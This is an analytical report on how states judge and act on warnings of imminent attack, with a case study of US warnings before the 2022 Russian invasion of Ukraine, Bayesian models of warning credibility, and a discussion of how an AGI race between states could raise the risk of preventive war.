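# Warnings of Imminent Attack in Technology Races: Belief, Restraint and Escalation

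## What a warning is, who receives it, and what a technology race adds

A warning of imminent attack is a statement that one state is about to make a harmful move against another. Such warnings are a routine part of diplomacy and intelligence work, and most concern armies. In April 1941 Winston Churchill told Joseph Stalin that German armoured divisions were moving into southern Poland. In the months before February 2022 the United States told Ukraine, its own allies and Russia that a Russian invasion was coming. Other warnings concern weapons that nobody has built yet. Refugee physicists persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the danger of a German atomic bomb, and analysts now ask what Washington or Beijing would do if it heard that the other was close to a decisive advance in artificial intelligence (AI).

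A government that receives a warning has to judge whether it is true, while the government giving it has to guess what listeners will do once they believe it. A warning that gives the victim time to prepare may also lead someone to attack first. The government giving the warning then has to decide whom to tell, and find wording and evidence that will convince them without exposing its spies. Most of the terms used to describe these tasks come from the study of bargaining between states.

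### Warnings and threats

A warning here means a statement about what someone other than the speaker will do, such as "they will cross the river on Tuesday." It differs from a threat, which concerns what the speaker will do, such as "if you cross the river, we will bomb your capital." The state or body that passes on a warning is its sender, and whoever hears it is a recipient.

The economist Schelling (1980), in *Strategy of Conflict*, distinguishes threats from warnings differently than this report does. He defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the moment comes, such as a householder's promise to shoot a trespasser. A householder who says he will call the police is only telling the trespasser the truth about his own incentives, and Schelling suggested the word "warning" for that case. Schelling's warnings are therefore about the speaker,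 while the ones in this report are about a rival. His observation that a threat depends on commitment is still relevant here. Nobody believes a man who threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour over an open window, unless he has somehow left himself no choice. A warning requires no commitment, but its sender still has to get a true statement believed, which can be just as hard.

States can also threaten without words. Slantchev points out in *Military Threats* that putting forces on alert, recalling reservists or dispatching a fleet is itself threatening, because a real attack would require the same steps. Sometimes those steps lead to war, but he judges that leaders more often take them to extract a concession. The preparations look the same in both cases, so a warning based on them may turn out to be a false alarm (a warning not followed by the predicted move) even if the analyst counted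 every tank correctly.

### The four routes

A warning can travel by four routes.

- To the expected target: Churchill told Stalin, whose country Germany was about to attack.
- To a third party, that is, an ally, a neutral state or an international body: in August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert.
- To the expected attacker, in the form "we know": in November 2021 William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow and told Russian officials that Washington had seen their preparations against Ukraine.
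- From a would-be attacker to a third party whose reaction it wants to learn: in July 1963 President Kennedy instructed his envoy Averell Harriman to tell Nikita Khrushchev how dangerous a nuclear-armed China would be, and to find out whether Moscow would accept American action to prevent it.

The sender hopes for something different on each route. A target can prepare its defences, a third party can add pressure or lend help, and an attacker who learns that he has lost surprise may call off the attack. An approach to a third party by the would-be attacker is unusual because the warning, which in Kennedy's message was about China, comes with a question about the sender's own plans. The third party therefore learns at least as much about the sender as about the supposed danger. Senders often use more than one route at a time, and messages leak from one to another.

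### Why recipients discount words

States have private information, which is knowledge of their own strength, plans and willingness to fight that outsiders cannot check. A sender's knowledge of a rival's plan is private in the same way. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that governments can't solve this problem simply by telling each other what they know, because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state that looks stronger or more determined than it is will get a better bargain.

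In Fearon's example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The statement was true, but it barely changed opinion in Berlin, where the state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia was making a threat, but recipients also discount warnings about a third party when the sender would benefit from being believed. In the spring of 1941 Britain was fighting Germany without a great-power ally and had good reason to want the Soviet Union in the war, so Stalin could easily explain Churchill's message about German tanks as an attempt to draw him in.

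In game theory, cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, whether it is true or false. It can still inform a recipient who is sure that the sender gains nothing by lying. A recipient who is not sure looks for a costly signal, which is a message or act whose cost would deter a sender without the claimed information or intention. Slantchev distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. An actor can sink costs, which it bears whatever happens next, or tie its hands by accepting costs that it bears only if it fails to do what it said. An actor that mobilises an army does both.

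The sender of a warning sinks costs when it publishes an intercept and so loses the source. It comes close to tying its hands when it publicly names a date, because it will look foolish if no attack comes that day. These terms fit warnings imperfectly because the sender does not control whether the attack happens, so an honest government can be blamed for a false alarm when the attacker changes his mind.

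Proving a claim can require revealing information that helps an opponent, as in Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought that they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence about both armies, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Had Russian leaders shared this estimate, they might have made concessions, and most historians think that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the strength of their forces, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The sender of a warning faces a similar problem, because the details that would make it convincing are often the ones that would show the rival where the leak is.

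### Pre-emption, prevention and the commitment problem

A recipient who believes a warning may decide to strike, and scholars distinguish two motives. Pre-emption is striking first because an attack seems imminent. Prevention is striking now because the rival will be stronger later, though no attack is imminent. Levy's *Preventive War* defines prevention as the use of force to head off an adverse shift of power between two states. *Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study for the US Air Force, treats Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as the standard case of pre-emption and its 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak as the standard case of prevention. On RAND's reading, international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one.

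The distinction between pre-emption and prevention is disputed. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report commissioned by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range analysis office, argues that the academics who insist on the distinction have trouble drawing it themselves, and that much of it expresses a moral preference. RAND partly agrees, treating the two as ends of a continuum. The distinction is still useful for studying warnings, because each motive depends on different information. A recipient inclined to pre-empt wants to know when the attack will come. One considering prevention cares less about the date than about the trend in relative power. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy makes the strength of the preventive motive depend on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and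 the chance of victory.

Both motives can lead to a war that neither side wanted, because a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later have an incentive to break. This is called the commitment problem. Fearon illustrates the pre-emptive version with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can make a believable promise not to. In the preventive version, one state is growing stronger. It would gladly promise today not to use its future strength, since that promise might save it from attack, but the weaker state knows that nothing will hold it to its word once it is strong. On Fearon's analysis, the weaker state may attack because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear an invasion. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell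 2006) traces preventive war and pre-emptive attack to a common mechanism of this kind.

German and Austrian fears of Russia before 1914 show how hard the problem is to solve. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not claim that this alone caused the war. History is somewhat reassuring about both motives. RAND finds pre-emptive attacks "quite rare", and Fearon, who thinks preventive motives are more common, doubts that they are often enough on their own to cause war. In principle, a rising state can also make a promise that does not depend on goodwill, by giving up or limiting some of the sources of its new strength.

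### What a technology race adds

In a technology race, two or more states compete to be first with a capability that each thinks will matter greatly. The race for the atomic bomb was one, and the current example is the rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs a broad range of important tasks at or above human level. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by political scientists and AI specialists, describes several features that make warnings harder to give and to judge.

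In an ordinary arms build-up, the side that falls behind can hope to catch up. But if an AI system could improve itself, leaders might fear that whoever built one first would stay ahead for good. The commitment problem would then be at its worst, because the winner would never again need the loser's consent to anything. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether this prospect could tempt states to go to war, either to deny a rival the lead or to secure it for themselves. The prospect itself is disputed. Fearon, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not free any country from the fear of nuclear retaliation. But warnings directly affect what leaders believe, and Karl Mueller argues in another chapter that stability depends more on those beliefs than on the true state of the technology.

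Evidence of progress is also technical and mostly out of sight. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a tank column, but the picture will not show what the machines inside are learning to do. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty monitoring progress towards AGI with any precision. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's economic and military secrets. A warning about a rival's programme will therefore tend to rest on intercepted conversations, defectors and inference, which few recipients have the specialists to check.

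The "imminent move" may be an attack, a test, as in the Kalahari, or a deployment, as with the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. It may also be a laboratory breakthrough, which need not be a hostile act, and even the rival's own scientists may not know when it will happen. It is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning of a breakthrough was a false alarm. The leading state in a race may also be warned that the laggard is planning to sabotage its laboratories, cut their power or attack their computers. By Mueller's account, such operations could stay covert.

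### What a believer may do, and three views of the result

A state that comes to believe in the danger has five broad responses.

A state that receives a warning may choose to do nothing. Mueller suggests, for example, that China might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, copy what it could and put the technology to better use. The state can also prepare its defences, which in a technology race includes making its economy and forces harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States build this kind of resilience rather than plan to win the race or slow it down.

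A state in a technology race can turn to diplomacy. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, meaning a promise not to exploit the other side's restraint. The state can also race faster, fearing that any pause would give its rival a decisive edge. A RAND newsletter compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who cannot rely on each other both make choices that leave them worse off. But it allows that Washington and Beijing might judge that the risks of speed outweigh the gain from being first.

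A warned state can also strike first. In RAND's earlier study, that decision depends on how certain the state is that the enemy will attack and how much it would gain by attacking first. The gain is political as well as military. In October 1973 Israel did not pre-empt Egypt because the political harm outweighed a considerable military gain. A warning mainly affects the state's certainty. Slantchev gives the example of a leader facing an ultimatum who prefers to wait if the chance of attack is below one half and to strike first if it is above. If told that an attack is almost certain, this leader strikes, even though the leader's preferences have not changed.

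That example supports one of three views about what warnings do. The first is that warnings restrain attackers, because an attacker who has lost surprise and faces a prepared target and alerted allies has less to gain by attacking. The second is that warnings provoke attacks, because a state that expects war or permanent inferiority has less to lose by striking now. The third is that warnings mostly go unheeded, because recipients suspect the sender's motives, remember earlier false alarms or cannot accept news that would upset their plans.

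## The warnings before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

All three views had supporters when the United States warned that Russia would attack Ukraine. American officials hoped that Russia would hold back once it learned how much they knew. Some allies feared that a strong response would bring on the attack, and most of the first foreign leaders to hear the warnings did not believe them. Few warnings are so well documented. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, sets out the events in order, but it relies heavily on interviews that American officials gave after the invasion had proved them right.

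### The autumn of 2021

In April 2021 American agencies saw tens of thousands of Russian troops moving towards Ukraine. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, thought Vladimir Putin was considering at least a limited incursion. The Kremlin then announced that the troops would go home, President Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, and the White House believed the crisis had passed. By then Ukrainians had watched Russian forces come and go near their border for seven years, so they had some reason to expect the next build-up to end the same way.

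In July Putin published a long essay claiming that Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians were one nation, which American officials read as a change in his thinking. Russia and Belarus held a large exercise called Zapad in September, and British officials noticed that important units did not go home when it ended. By mid-October Biden's advisers could show him satellite pictures, intercepted communications and reports from human sources. They also had evidence that Russia was stockpiling food and munitions beside its troops.

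General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Biden to expect an attack on several fronts in winter, when tanks could cross the frozen ground more easily. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within days, while Russian military intelligence eliminated President Volodymyr Zelensky and installed a government friendlier to Russia. A third force would advance to the Dnieper, and a fourth would move up from Crimea. After a pause, the army would push west to a line between Belarus and Moldova, leaving a smaller Ukraine to the west of it.

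Some people in the administration still thought the build-up was only meant to intimidate. But British intelligence agreed with the American judgment, and Biden decided to prepare for an invasion. According to Jones, he wanted to help Ukraine defend itself, hold NATO together and avoid a war between the United States and Russia. The last aim limited what he could threaten Russia with.

Within about a week, Washington had warned its allies, Ukraine and Russia. At the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October, Biden described some of the intelligence to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. On 2 November Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, briefed Zelensky privately at the climate conference in Glasgow. Burns went to Moscow but spoke to Putin by phone from the Kremlin, because Putin was isolating in Sochi during the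 pandemic. He described the consequences Russia would face if it invaded, and came home believing that Putin had already decided to attack.

### Why Kyiv held back

Zelensky found Blinken's information too general and at odds with what the United States was doing. In August Washington had sent Ukraine mainly defensive weapons, and he thought a government expecting a huge invasion would have sent more powerful ones much earlier. He wanted action that only a government that believed the warning would take, and had so far received only statements. When his foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, heard the same warning at the State Department in mid-November and pressed for details, the Americans offered none.

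Zelensky was afraid of panic too. In January he asked Biden to calm the messaging because the talk of invasion was upsetting the markets, and he later explained that chaos would have driven people out of the country just when it needed them. Full mobilisation was also risky because Putin might call it a provocation. Ukraine would have faced these problems whether or not the Russians came. His advisers had complained that Washington was doing too little to deter Russia, but they also worried that its predictions might start a war.

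Burns brought much more specific information to Kyiv on 12 January 2022. He told Zelensky that Russian troops would drive south from Belarus to overthrow the government, and that they planned to seize the airport at Hostomel, north-west of the capital, to fly in reinforcements. Blinken followed a week later. Zelensky still declined to call publicly for mobilisation.

Ukraine's military and intelligence services were more willing to believe the Americans. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said in November that Russia would attack in January or February, and that his service's estimate of the timing almost matched the American one. Valery Zaluzhny, the commander-in-chief, pressed for faster mobilisation but met political resistance. Budanov's agency had worked closely with the CIA for years, and the Americans had built twelve secret bases near the Russian border to intercept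 communications. The agency could therefore compare the warning with its own evidence, though even the services making contingency plans remained somewhat sceptical that Russia would attack.

### Doubt among the allies

In mid-November Haines went to Brussels to brief NATO's thirty ambassadors and the heads of the allied intelligence services. French and German officials replied that Russia did not have enough troops in place to occupy Ukraine. Others thought the build-up was an exercise or a bluff, or expected a small operation at most. Jones, quoting *The Guardian*'s reconstruction of February 2026, reports that some of the intelligence chiefs "dismissed the idea of an invasion out of hand." Some of their colleagues thought too firm a response might provoke the invasion the Americans predicted. Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted the American evidence.

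The doubters also pointed out that Ukraine's government was unconvinced. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Zelensky had economic reasons to play down the danger in public. When the allies asked for more proof, the United States and Britain shared some but withheld most of their raw intelligence to protect its sources.

Many Europeans remembered 2003, when the American and British governments had used faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons to argue for an invasion. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) finds that French intelligence officers were suspicious of Anglo-American motives because the information was clearly meant to influence French policy. Russian officials brought up Iraq whenever they could. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered that intelligence had been used to start a war in Iraq, whereas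 now "we are trying to stop a war." His reply addressed American motives but not the possibility that the United States had misread the evidence.

The French also thought a full invasion made no sense for Russia. General Thierry Burkhard, chief of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had judged it too damaging for Russia and expected Moscow to choose another course. They were right about the damage but wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation, an error intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. General Eric Vidaud lost his post as head of French military intelligence soon after the invasion, reportedly over inadequate briefings on Ukraine. Teirilä (2024), in *Deterrence by Exposure?*, notes that earlier failures also counted against him.

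After about a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to begin planning in case it was right. This agreement was probably the most useful thing the Americans achieved that autumn. Planning took few resources, and an ally could join in without accepting the forecast or admitting that its own analysts were wrong.

Germany was the last to change its position. Olaf Scholz, who became chancellor in December, at first wanted a "new start" with Moscow and described Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a private business project. By mid-February he was warning Russia of serious consequences and calling its claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine "ridiculous". But he would not publicly threaten to cancel the pipeline until Russia recognised two breakaway Ukrainian regions on 21 February, or promise Kyiv lethal weapons until Russia invaded.

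The German foreign intelligence service was also late. Its head, Bruno Kahl, has since said that the service was confident of an invasion two weeks beforehand, but on 16 February it told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack but had not given the order. Kahl was in Kyiv when the war began and had to escape by road. Berlin did not lack information, since German academics and think-tank researchers had been publishing accurate warnings all winter.

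Dylan and Maguire think that American and British disclosures helped persuade Scholz, because legislators and journalists who had read them began to press his government. The timing fits, but the Russian force was also growing during those weeks, which may have persuaded him as much as anything American officials said.

### Publishing the secrets

In 2014, American intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew about the unmarked Russian soldiers in Crimea. Several of Biden's advisers had served in that administration and did not want this to happen again. After Burns's failure in Moscow and the poor reception in Brussels, Biden chose disclosure. Officials proposed releasing information that might disrupt Russian plans or propaganda, and intelligence specialists decided what the government could release without revealing how it had obtained the information.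 Britain set up a similar process after its Joint Intelligence Committee judged an invasion "highly likely" late in 2021. One British insider described seeing highly classified material on his desk one day and in public the next.

The White House tested public disclosure on 3 December by leaking a document to *The Washington Post*. The document included a map and satellite photographs, and it predicted an offensive early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. More disclosures followed in the new year.

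- On 14 January the Pentagon said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own side in eastern Ukraine.
- On 20 January Washington named four Ukrainians, two of them sitting members of parliament, whom it accused of working for Russia, and said that Moscow was recruiting officials to take over the government.
- On 28 January officials revealed that Russia was building field hospitals and stockpiling blood.
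- On 3 February the State Department described a plan for a fake video of a massacre, with corpses and with actors playing the mourners.
- On 16 February, when Moscow claimed to be withdrawing troops, American officials said that it had recently added perhaps 7,000.

Officials called the practice "prebuttal", meaning that they answered a false story before Russia could tell it. Outsiders could check the claims about troops against commercial satellite images and social media videos, and many did, but they had no way to check the claims about plots. When Ned Price, the State Department spokesman, announced the claim about the fake video, an Associated Press reporter asked him for the declassified evidence. Price said he had just delivered it, and the reporter replied that he had delivered only allegations. Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division, worried that if Putin knew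 where his government was leaking, he might be planting stories for the Americans to publish.

The forecasts of the date caused more trouble. On 10 February the agencies told the White House to expect the attack around the 16th or 17th, and Biden gave allied leaders the 16th as the date. No attack came that day. According to Jones, the administration moved from a specific date to a range and finally stopped giving dates, by which time people were accusing it of crying wolf. Russian secrecy was partly to blame. Moscow had not told field commanders the plan, and many soldiers near the border did not know they were about to fight, so to the American analysts listening to them, the army did not seem to expect a war.

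The last private warning was more precise than the earlier ones. On the evening of 22 February, while Kuleba was still in the State Department building, senior officials in Washington learned that the full invasion was about to begin. Within fifteen minutes, two intelligence officials obtained clearance to tell him. Kuleba then told Zelensky to prepare the country for war. He later said that he had received details of the Russian units, their targets and the order of their attacks. The invasion began at four in the morning on 24 February.

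### What the senders got wrong

The Americans expected Ukraine to resist but thought Kyiv would fall quickly. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, remembers being told that the country would be conquered in four or five days. American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment."

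Analysts can count tanks more easily than they can measure morale, and Western governments had overestimated the Russian army. The collapse of the Afghan government in August 2021 may also have made the Americans wary of trusting another partner to hold out.

Moscow made the same mistake. American intelligence indicated that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. An invasion looked much more sensible to anyone who believed this than it did to the French. The Americans may have found the attack easier to predict because they shared some of Putin's illusions. A recipient should judge a sender's forecast of an attack separately from its forecast of the result, since the sender can predict the attack correctly and still be badly wrong about the result.

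The error mattered because a government that expects its partner to collapse within a week has less reason to send it heavy weapons. Such a government also cannot convincingly tell the attacker that he will lose. That message might have discouraged Putin more than hearing that he would be caught.

### Ukraine's preparations

The warnings helped Ukraine prepare, though less than their detail might suggest. In December an American military team arrived in Kyiv to look for Russian malware in the country's transport and military networks. In January the United States and Ukraine opened a secure line between the Ukrainian military and the American command in Stuttgart. The intelligence also strengthened the case in London for sending anti-tank missiles, which proved important in the first weeks of the war. Ukrainian intelligence officers made contingency plans and held an exercise.

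But many Ukrainian commanders still expected the main attack to come in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had gone on since 2014, and thought the Russian force north of Kyiv was a diversion. When the invasion began, Russian forces there outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one, and they achieved tactical surprise at Hostomel, the airport that Burns had named six weeks earlier. Ukrainian counter-attacks then inflicted heavy losses on the Russian airborne troops. Zelensky had received an accurate warning in good time, but it had not persuaded the army to change its view of where the war would be fought.

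### Allied unity and Russian pretexts

Putin had expected a weak Western response. Jones attributes this to Germany's change of chancellor, President Macron's upcoming election, Britain's struggling economy, and Europe's dependence on Russian oil and gas. Russia had also built up financial reserves to help it withstand sanctions. In 2014 the allies had been divided and slow, partly because Washington had shared little of what it knew.

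This time several governments agreed on financial and trade restrictions days before the invasion, and military aid to Ukraine increased within two days of it. The warnings helped make the response fast, since officials had used the preceding months to plan it, but they contributed less to governments' willingness to act. Scholz had heard the warnings for months, but he changed German policy on weapons and the pipeline only after Russia had acted. Burns has said that the quality of American intelligence helped cement the alliance, which may be true, but he was not a neutral judge.

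Disclosure worked best against Russia's pretexts. In February the Kremlin and its proxies blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the Donbas, accused it of genocide and claimed that it was preparing a radioactive incident. Few Western governments believed them. As the invasion began, Sir Richard Moore, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, said that no disinformation could now hide that Russia had planned an unprovoked attack. Dylan and Maguire suggest that by then the main aim of the American and British governments had changed from deterring the invasion to winning the argument about who was responsible for it.

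Even here, the effect is hard to isolate. The Russian fabrications were crude, and Dylan and Maguire observe that independent analysts needed little help from governments to expose them. The accuracy of a prebuttal is also hard to test, because if a predicted fake never appears, the disclosure may have stopped it or the plan may never have existed.

The practice could easily become careless. Washington kept releasing intelligence after the invasion, and one American official said of these releases that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it." A government that works on that principle will eventually publish something false, and fewer people will then believe its next warning.

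### Whether disclosure could have deterred Russia

Teirilä examines the warnings as an attempt at "deterrence by exposure". The international lawyer Alfred Rubin had used a similar phrase about twenty years earlier, when he argued that exposing and embarrassing the perpetrators of genocide was better than sending an army. The idea is that publishing an invasion plan makes it so hard to deny that the attacker abandons it. Teirilä compares this with crime prevention, where a would-be offender has to fear both being caught and being punished. Disclosure could ensure that Russia was caught, but Putin also had to believe that the punishment would be certain and severe.

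On one reading, the West could have deterred Putin but failed to. Boris Johnson told Parliament on 25 January that publishing the intelligence would contribute to "credible deterrence", and Blinken has said that the administration hoped to avert a war. By that standard the effort failed. Critics can argue that the threatened punishment was too weak. Biden would not fight for Ukraine, the sanctions had not yet been imposed, and Germany would not publicly threaten to give up its pipeline. As late as December, Sullivan was saying that Putin had not yet decided whether to invade. If he was right, earlier arms deliveries and a united threat of sanctions might have dissuaded Putin.

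The other reading is that nothing the West was prepared to do could have stopped Putin. Burns thought in November that Putin had decided to attack because his chance to control Ukraine was slipping away. Exposing the plan does not remove that preventive motive. Losing surprise matters most to an attacker who depends on it, and Putin seems to have relied instead on a quick Ukrainian collapse and a weak Western reaction. His subordinates were afraid to correct him. Teirilä adds that it is harder to deter an attack on someone else's territory than on one's own, and harder still during a crisis, when the attacker may see few other options.

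The evidence supports this second reading, at least for disclosure alone. Putin learned in November that Washington knew his plans, watched it publish many of them, and invaded anyway. Whether disclosure backed by a much stronger threat would have worked depends largely on when he decided to invade, and only Russian records are likely to show that.

Dylan and Maguire raise the possibility that exposure made things worse, because Putin could no longer back down without losing face. This seems doubtful, since Moscow had insisted that its troops were near Ukraine for exercises or defence. Putin could have sent them home, declared that he had been telling the truth and mocked the Americans for their hysteria.

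Blinken believes that disclosure at least delayed the attack. Jones argues that the leaks spread distrust among Russian officials and forced them to rework their plans, which gave Ukraine and its allies more time. American intercepts suggested that some Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans in the press. But the Beijing Winter Olympics could also explain the timing. Officials predicted that Putin would wait until the games were over to avoid embarrassing China, and a Western intelligence report alleged that Beijing had asked him to wait. The games ended on 20 February, four days before the invasion.

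If the disclosures had deterred Putin, the public would probably have concluded that the intelligence was wrong, because a warning that prevents a war looks much the same afterwards as a false alarm. Something like this happened in 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait because it believed an Iraqi attack was imminent, and no attack came. Failures of deterrence by exposure are therefore easier to document than successes, and one should be careful about concluding from Ukraine that it never works.

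## How a recipient should judge whether a warning is true

The European and Ukrainian officials who doubted the American warnings in 2021 had sensible reasons, such as Washington's mistake about Iraq. A recipient can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to decide how much such reasons should count. The rule combines the recipient's earlier estimate of the danger with how well the source distinguishes real danger from its absence.

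### What one warning is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 2% chance that its neighbour will attack in a given month. This is its prior, or its belief before it hears any warning. An ally's intelligence service then warns of an attack. The service warns before 80% of real attacks, but it also warns in 10% of months when no attack is coming.

In 1,000 such months, the neighbour would attack in 20, and the service would warn of 16 of those attacks. It would also warn in 98 of the 980 quiet months. The government would therefore hear 114 warnings, of which 16 would be true, so after any one of them it should put the chance of attack at 16 in 114, or about 14%. The chance is this low, even though the service catches four attacks out of five, because quiet months are so common that false alarms in a tenth of them far outnumber the true warnings.

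The calculation is quicker in odds. A 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. The service is eight times as likely to warn before an attack as in a quiet month (80% against 10%), so its warning multiplies the odds by eight, giving 8 to 49. A recipient who cannot estimate these numbers can still ask how likely the sender would have been to give the same warning if no attack were coming.

A second warning of the same quality multiplies the odds by eight again, and belief rises to 57%. This holds only if the sources are independent, so that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the second service is repeating what the first told it, belief should stay at 14%. Often the recipient cannot tell whether the sources are independent. If it thinks there is an even chance that the second service is only repeating the first, its belief should rise to about 21%. Services hide their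 sources even from friendly governments, so two governments can sincerely confirm each other's reports without knowing that both rely on the same informant.

The prior matters as much as the quality of the source.

| Chance of attack before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |

Silence is also evidence. If the service in the example gives no warning, the chance of attack falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Other kinds of silence can raise the chance. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a Bayesian model to the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misread. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple 2024) recounts that the naval intelligence officer Edward Layton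 assumed the carriers were quiet because they were still in home waters. He needed to compare how often carriers fell silent in port with how often they would do so on the way to an attack.

### When the chance is high enough to act

An attack with a 14% chance probably will not come, but the government may still be right to prepare for it. Suppose precautions would cost 5 and avert a loss of 50, measured in the same units. The government should act when the probability of attack exceeds the cost divided by the loss averted, which is 5/50, or 10%. At 14%, the precautions save 7 on average and cost 5.

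A government that follows this rule will respond to many false alarms. In the example, it should act on every warning even though about six in seven are false. If it punishes its analysts for every false alarm, they will learn to keep quiet until the evidence is overwhelming.

Precautions may do less good by then. If reservists reach the border only after the battle has begun, calling them up might avert a loss of 20 instead of 50, which raises the threshold for calling them up to 25%. Waiting makes sense only if the recipient's belief grows faster than this threshold. The analyst in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* faces the same choice between alerting a decision maker at once and waiting to learn more, and must consider how long a useful response would take.

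Each precaution has its own threshold. Cancelling leave or checking fuel stocks causes little disruption and may be worth doing at a 2% chance of attack, while a general mobilisation needs much stronger evidence. A government therefore does not have to accept or reject a warning as a whole. The rule assumes that precautions do not change the chance of attack, which is doubtful when they look threatening to the other state.

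### Why a sender that warns too often is ignored

The sender usually bears little of the burden of the precautions it recommends. Suppose the ally would suffer as much as the recipient from a successful attack, but would bear only 1 of the 5 units of burden that precautions impose. Its threshold is then 1/50, or 2%, so it will want the recipient to prepare in some cases where the recipient would rather not.

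Now suppose the ally finds alarming evidence ten times. Nine times the evidence implies a 4% chance of attack, and once it implies 40%, but the ally gives the same urgent warning every time. A recipient that knows this but cannot see the evidence should put the chance of attack at the average, 7.6%. That is below its threshold of 10%, so it ignores every warning, including the one based on evidence of a 40% chance.

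If the ally had kept quiet when the chance of attack was 4%, the recipient would have believed its warning when the chance was 40%, and would have accepted a loss of 5 to avoid an average loss of 20. Both governments end up worse off, although the ally never lied about seeing a danger. Analysts can have the same effect on their own leaders if they expect blame for a missed attack but none for a wasted mobilisation.

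The ally could try to solve this by stating how strong its evidence is. But if it wants precautions at a 4% chance of attack, it has a reason to say 40%, and the recipient will discount the number as it discounted the warning. The ally will do better if exaggerating costs it something, for example if it agrees to pay part of the bill for mobilisation. If it paid half, its threshold would rise to 5%, and it would no longer want to give a warning at 4%.

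### Kydd's model of a biased messenger

In the last example, both governments wanted to prevent the attack and differed only over cost. Messengers can also have a stake in the dispute itself. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd asks when one side will believe a mediator who says the other is willing to fight.

Leaders have responded differently to similar warnings from mediators. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell General Leopoldo Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Slobodan Milošević. The Russians told Milošević to take the danger of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

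Kydd's model works as follows.

1. Two states are in dispute over something that they can divide. One is content with the present division. Its rival may be willing to fight for more, depending on how costly war would be for it, and only the rival knows that cost.
2. A mediator receives a clue about the rival's willingness to fight. The clue is right more often than wrong.
3. The mediator tells the contented state that the rival is likely to fight, or that it is not. The message is cheap talk.
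4. The contented state makes an offer, which is more generous if it has come to believe that the rival will fight.
5. The rival accepts the offer or goes to war, and war is costly for the mediator as well as for the two states.

A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to lie when the clue suggests that the rival will back down. An honest report would lead the contented state to make a small offer, and war would follow if the clue was wrong. A lie would produce a larger offer and make war less likely. With the values Kydd uses in his figures, where the clue is right 60% of the time, his formulas give a 20% risk of war after an honest report and about 3% after a lie. The mediator will therefore say "they will fight" whatever the clue suggests. The contented state knows this, so it learns nothing from the warning, even when the warning is true.

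A mediator who favours the rival has an even stronger reason to exaggerate, which is how Kydd explains Haig's failure. A mediator who favours the contented state dislikes needless concessions and would be glad to report that the rival is bluffing, so the contented state can believe this mediator's warning that the rival will fight. In Kydd's view, Milošević could trust what Russia said about NATO because Russia sympathised with Serbia.

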